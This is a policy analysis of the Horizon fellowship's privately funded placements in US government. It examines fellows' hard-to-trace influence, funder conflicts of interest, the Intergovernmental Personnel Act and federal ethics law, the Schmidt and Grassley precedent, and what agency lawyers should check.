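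So the fellowship probably brings some people into government who would not otherwise have gone, or brings them in sooner. The evidence isn't enough to estimate how many, and it is most limited for the agency track, for which Horizon publishes no separate career figures.

### Why a fellow's influence is hard to trace

Outsiders can follow a fellow's career but usually can't see the fellow's effect on policy, because agencies publish documents under their own names after many people have worked on them.

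The laboratory instruments rule, for example, covers advanced flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of individual cells at once, and certain mass spectrometers for studying proteins, according to *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS was concerned that biotechnology, especially combined with AI, could strengthen rival countries' militaries. FDD (2025) explained that these instruments produce high-quality data for training AI systems that do biological design.

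That is almost exactly what the BIS fellow studied. He may have supplied analysis for the rule, arrived after it came out and studied its effects, or worked on something else within the same broad subject. Without the dates of his placement, outsiders can't rule out even the simplest alternatives. Even if he wrote a memo that fed into the rule, BIS might have reached the same decision without it.

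Host offices don't always disclose what their fellows worked on. When the Washington Examiner asked Senator Jim Banks's office whether its Horizon fellow had helped shape a bill on chip exports, the office did not respond. Agencies have similar reasons not to disclose who drafted what, particularly on national security matters.

Horizon told the Examiner that "fellows' work is entirely driven by their host organization". If so, Horizon can't easily take much credit for the resulting policies, though it could fairly claim to have helped offices do their work better. Former supervisors can best judge whether it did. Horizon's 2026 job notice lists surveys of hiring managers among the job's duties, so it may already have some of their answers. Outsiders would learn more from those answers, published with the dates and duties of each placement, than from another percentage about fellows' careers.

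## Whether privately paid fellows should work inside agencies

The dispute over Horizon's fellows began with Congress. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an October 2023 investigation by the news outlet Politico, found Horizon fellows working with four senators active in AI policy and on two committees. It mentioned fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State only briefly. Most of the critics in the article were worried about people who help write bills, so their objections don't all apply equally to agencies.

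### The IPA doesn't seem to cover Congress

Politico wrote that the IPA lets nonprofits pay fellows on Capitol Hill. The Fortune newsletter *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) repeated the claim within days, and the Washington Examiner repeated it in 2025.

The IPA does not appear to cover fellows in congressional offices. It allows assignments to a "Federal agency", which Title 5 of the U.S. Code defines with a list. Like the regulation, the statute names a few legislative bodies, such as the Botanic Garden, but not members' offices or committees. OPM may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's office is not very similar to the bodies listed, and there is no sign that OPM has added any. Congressional fellows presumably work under Congress's own rules.

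The mistake matters because the IPA also subjects its assignees to federal conflict-of-interest law, so agency fellows who come in under it face legal limits that neither report described.

### The funder's interests

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress". The Examiner reused his quote two years later, so its report adds no new evidence on this point.

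Open Philanthropy had ties to the AI industry. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. When Politico published its article, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for government licences for advanced AI. She thought only a few companies could meet the requirements, and licensing would entrench them.

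Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that such rules would burden the richest companies most and give start-ups an advantage. He called it "misguided" to think that the group or its grantees acted for financial gain. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing a few months earlier, which makes it harder to argue that fellows who favoured it would have been acting on the company's behalf.

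The financial version of this objection is fairly weak, but a funder can have an interest in policy without making money from it. Open Philanthropy openly wanted government to pay more attention to catastrophic risks, and it paid for people who might help. Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon doesn't direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Both claims may be true, but a funder can still advance its cause just by increasing the number of people in government who know and care about the subject.

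This also applies to agencies. An agency fellow has less freedom than a congressional one, since a rule usually has to get past lawyers and other offices. But agencies also make decisions about individual companies, such as whether to grant an export licence, and a donor's investments could matter a great deal in those decisions.

### Who gets selected

Politico found a document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, describing the candidates the fellowship would consider. They included people who shared Open Philanthropy's concern with global catastrophes and the long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also wrote in the document that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation".

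These statements are compatible if the shared interest was preferred but not required. The team's forum post from the first round supports that reading, since it called such candidates particularly welcome. That preference is harder to reconcile with what both organisations told Politico in 2023, that they did not screen fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. The old language was no longer on Horizon's fellowship page, so Horizon may have changed the policy after it took over.

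The evidence since then is mixed. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That is good evidence against partisan bias, but people who fear an AI catastrophe can work for either party. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows' views on effective altruism and export controls vary widely. Some fellows have also published essays opposing the apocalyptic arguments and burdensome AI regulation, which is more useful evidence.

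Even without screening, people worried about AI would probably be overrepresented, because they are more likely to hear about the fellowship and to want this kind of work. Agencies face the same problem as Congress, since Horizon chooses the pool of candidates before any host sees it. Interviews help, but an office with no AI experts may not realise that a candidate's view is contested.

### Who knows where the money comes from

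David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked Politico's readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for Congress's foreign policy experts through a seemingly independent foundation. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the arrangement was "all kind of hidden".

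That is too strong a description of the fellows, because Politico found many of them on Horizon's own website. It is a fairer description of Horizon's funding, since Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share still came from Open Philanthropy, and much of Horizon's later income came through donor-advised funds.

The objection is stronger for agencies than for Congress. A senator's staff is small enough that everyone on it can know who pays the fellow. An agency memo may pass through several offices and lose its author's name, so the official who relies on it may not know that a privately paid person wrote the first draft.

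Officials may also overestimate how many independent experts agree. Open Philanthropy provided almost all of CSET's funding, and in spring 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation, another think tank, more than $15 million for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner. An official might get the same recommendation from a fellow, a RAND report and a CSET paper. All three may be right, and both think tanks say donors don't influence their conclusions, but the official should know that the sources had a funder in common.

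### Attention to present harms

Raji and Venkatasubramanian also argued that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest. A RAND spokesperson replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. He gave examples of fellows' work that had little to do with catastrophe, including auditing AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. One fellow had worked on an immediate problem, helping to run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free COVID tests and masks.

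Venkatasubramanian's argument about limited attention fits Congress better than the executive branch. Agencies have standing duties, and CISA can work on AI-enabled hacking without stopping another agency from enforcing civil rights law.

If donors pay for experts in only some parts of government, those parts will get better at dealing with AI than the rest, even if every fellow is scrupulously neutral. The host agencies in the public record work mostly on security, health emergencies, trade and technology. None is chiefly a civil rights or consumer protection agency, and the AI Rapid Response Fellowship is limited to AI security. These placements might reflect what fellows want or which offices ask for them. Horizon could help settle which by publishing the offices that sought a fellow and didn't get one.

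### Dependence on donors, and the public alternatives

An agency that can get an expert for free has less reason to push for a permanent post. If the donor later stops funding the placement, the agency loses the expertise. Horizon largely accepts this. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped for a day when such fellowships "are no longer necessary". He also said that agencies need their own experts, partly to avoid being overpowered by corporate lobbyists.

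Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024) reach a similar view in *Governing by Assignment*, the Stanford study of the IPA. They don't think assignments can fundamentally change the federal workforce, but they consider them far better than leaving the work undone. IPA assignees filled nearly one in eight full-time positions at the National Science Foundation in 2022, so it is possible for an agency to rely heavily on temporary staff.

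The simplest way to pay for such fellows with public money is for the host agency to reimburse Horizon under the IPA. The fellows would do the same job, although Horizon would still have chosen the candidates.

Tech Force goes further because the government runs the recruitment itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End* credits it with better marketing than earlier efforts and new partnerships with the private sector. Its main criticism is that each agency still makes its own selections and offers, so candidates don't benefit from one fast process. The federation places its own fellows, so it has some interest in pointing out a rival route's shortcomings, but the criticism is specific and plausible.

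Public pay doesn't remove every conflict of interest. A Tech Force recruit may own shares in a technology company or hope to work for one afterwards, and the program's partnerships with companies make this more likely. Tech Force is better than a privately funded fellowship at keeping donors out of federal staffing, but not obviously better at keeping industry out.

### What the law requires of agency fellows

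The U.S. Code treats an IPA assignee on detail as an agency employee under laws on conflicts of interest, outside pay, financial disclosure, procurement, confidential information and lobbying with public money. *Assignments to and from States*, a part of the Code, extends the same treatment to people from eligible nonprofits.

Section 209 of the federal criminal code normally bars federal employees from accepting a salary for their government work from anyone but the government. The rule also applies to IPA assignees, but Cui and colleagues explain that pay under an IPA agreement is lawful because Congress specifically provided for it. They also raised a possible constitutional problem, based on a case then before the Supreme Court about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding. The Court upheld that funding in May 2024, so the risk is now lower.

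Sections 203 and 205 limit when employees may represent outsiders in dealings with the government. For example, a fellow should not negotiate a placement agreement with an agency on Horizon's behalf.

Section 208 is the main conflict-of-interest rule. It bars a fellow from participating personally and substantially in a "particular matter" if the fellow or the fellow's outside employer has a financial interest in it. A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small identifiable group of them. Broad policy that affects a large and varied population doesn't count.

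From 2011 to 2014, an IPA assignee at the Department of Housing and Urban Development helped lead a policy office while still deputy director of a nonprofit that represented organisations the office regulated. The department's inspector general called this an "inherent conflict of interest".

Horizon doesn't represent AI companies, so its fellows are in a much better position. But Section 208 doesn't address the critics' main concern, because it covers the finances of the fellow and of Horizon but not those of Horizon's donors. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic would not by itself stop a fellow from working on a matter that affected Anthropic, so a fellow could comply with the rule and still do the kind of work that Stretton objected to.

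Disclosure is also patchy. An assignee's position determines whether they must file a financial report and whether the public can see it. Cui and colleagues report that a detailee whose duties were created for one project generally doesn't have to file a public report, though ethics officials can require one if the job is equivalent to a senior post. Journalists can request IPA agreements under freedom of information law. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, recommended that OPM collect fuller data on assignees. OPM objected that this would be a needless burden and would discourage use of the IPA.

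The legal risk also depends on what the agency uses the assignee for. Cui and colleagues distinguish three uses.

| Use | Example | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Programme officers at the National Science Foundation | Steering grants or contracts to the home organisation |
| Leadership | Principal deputy in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division | Holding powers that require a formal appointment under the Constitution |
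| Projects | Academics doing part-time research for an agency | Continuing to work for the home organisation at the same time |

The staffing risk has arisen before. In the 1990s, a Defense Department manager on loan from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory directed $40.8 million of purchases, including about $11 million that went to Livermore. The office sought a waiver only after he had started.

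Most Horizon placements are staffing assignments, because the fellows do ordinary policy work full time for a year or two. A placement that involves only research is closer to a project assignment, but because it is full time, the fellow has less opportunity to mix the two jobs. Placements at agencies that fund research, such as DARPA, need more care. Senior fellows who run workstreams come closest to leadership. An agency that wants to give a fellow a standing post with real authority, such as chief AI officer, would do better to hire the person as a federal employee first.

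### Eric Schmidt and the Grassley review

Others faced these questions before Horizon did. In 2022 journalists reported that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was helping to pay for science and technology staff in the Biden administration. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the privacy group EPIC, pointed out that Schmidt was heavily invested in AI companies while gaining influence over AI policy.

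Schmidt's philanthropic company, Schmidt Futures, reportedly could not fund IPA posts directly, so it gave money to a Federation of American Scientists project that could. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* counted at least 24 of the federation's fellows in influential posts. According to InfluenceWatch, Schmidt Futures and the federation replied that no single funder supplied more than 30% of the project's money.

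Senator Chuck Grassley opened a review in January 2023. In a letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Grassley (2023) described an internal email about Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. According to the email, the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. Aidinoff spent six weeks as a federation fellow and then became the White House office's acting chief of staff. Grassley gave the office two weeks to provide a list of assignees, their duties and agreements, and correspondence with Schmidt's organisations. Federal News Network reported that he asked ten agencies, including the Department of Energy, for a full accounting.

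Grassley doesn't appear to have published any findings from the review. The U.S. Code text issued in June 2025 lists no amendment to the law's key definitions since 2014. The review drew attention to the IPA, but there is no public sign that it changed how agencies use the law.

The Schmidt case was worse than Horizon's partly because officials seem to have looked for a donor to pay someone they had already chosen, whereas Horizon picks fellows first and hosts then interview them. Schmidt also had large investments in companies that federal technology policy could affect. But Horizon looks worse in its funding, because a single grant from Good Ventures supplied about 40% of its income over its first three years.

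There is also no sign of a congressional inquiry into Horizon, or of a new rule against privately paid fellows, in 2025 or 2026. The Trump administration seems to accept such fellows. Horizon was still recruiting for federal departments in 2026, and it built the AI Rapid Response Fellowship around new White House demands on agencies. If Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House office that Grassley wrote to, is still on Horizon's board, he should stay out of decisions about placing Horizon fellows in that office.

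### What an agency lawyer should check

The first question is who pays the fellow. The data scientist who studied export controls at BIS was a Horizon fellow, but public records don't show whether the bureau reimbursed any of his pay or which donors covered the rest. A lawyer can ask Horizon to name its largest donors, including those behind donor-advised funds, and to say whether any of them gave money for this placement. If Horizon refused, the agency could turn down the fellow.

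A general study of whether export controls reduce risks from AI and biology probably isn't a particular matter under Section 208. Drafting controls on a few kinds of laboratory instrument might be one, because a small group of companies makes those instruments. Deciding one company's application for an export licence certainly would be. A fellow could move from the first task to the last within months, so the lawyer should review the work again whenever the fellow's duties change.

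The IPA agreement must name a supervisor, and that person should make the final decisions. Cui and colleagues think assignees may legally perform even functions reserved for government employees. Some agencies disagree, but supervision largely avoids the problem. However, if nobody else at BIS could judge the data scientist's analysis, a second expert with no connection to Horizon should have read it.

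The agency's ethics officials decide whether a fellow's position requires a financial disclosure report. With very little effort, the agency can disclose more than the law requires by publishing the fellow's name, employer, dates and duties, and by noting on internal drafts that a Horizon fellow wrote them. Public information about the export control fellow's work comes from Horizon, not from BIS.

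Recusal, which means stepping aside from a matter, depends first on the fellow's own finances. If the data scientist owned shares in a chip designer, he would normally have had to sell them, get a waiver or avoid matters that could affect their value. Section 208 wouldn't require him to step aside because of a donor's investments. The agency could add such a requirement to the agreement, for example by keeping him off matters involving any company in which a major Horizon donor holds a large stake.

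The last thing to check is the fellow's next job. The Washington Examiner presented the export control fellow's offer of further government work as a sign of Horizon's lasting influence. That is fair in that Horizon selected him, but a federal job would also end his financial dependence on Horizon. An offer from a chip company would be more worrying. Federal rules treat a job offer as a possible financial interest, so he might have to step aside from matters affecting that company even before he accepted. Fellows should learn about these rules on their first day, since people on one-year terms start looking for their next job early.
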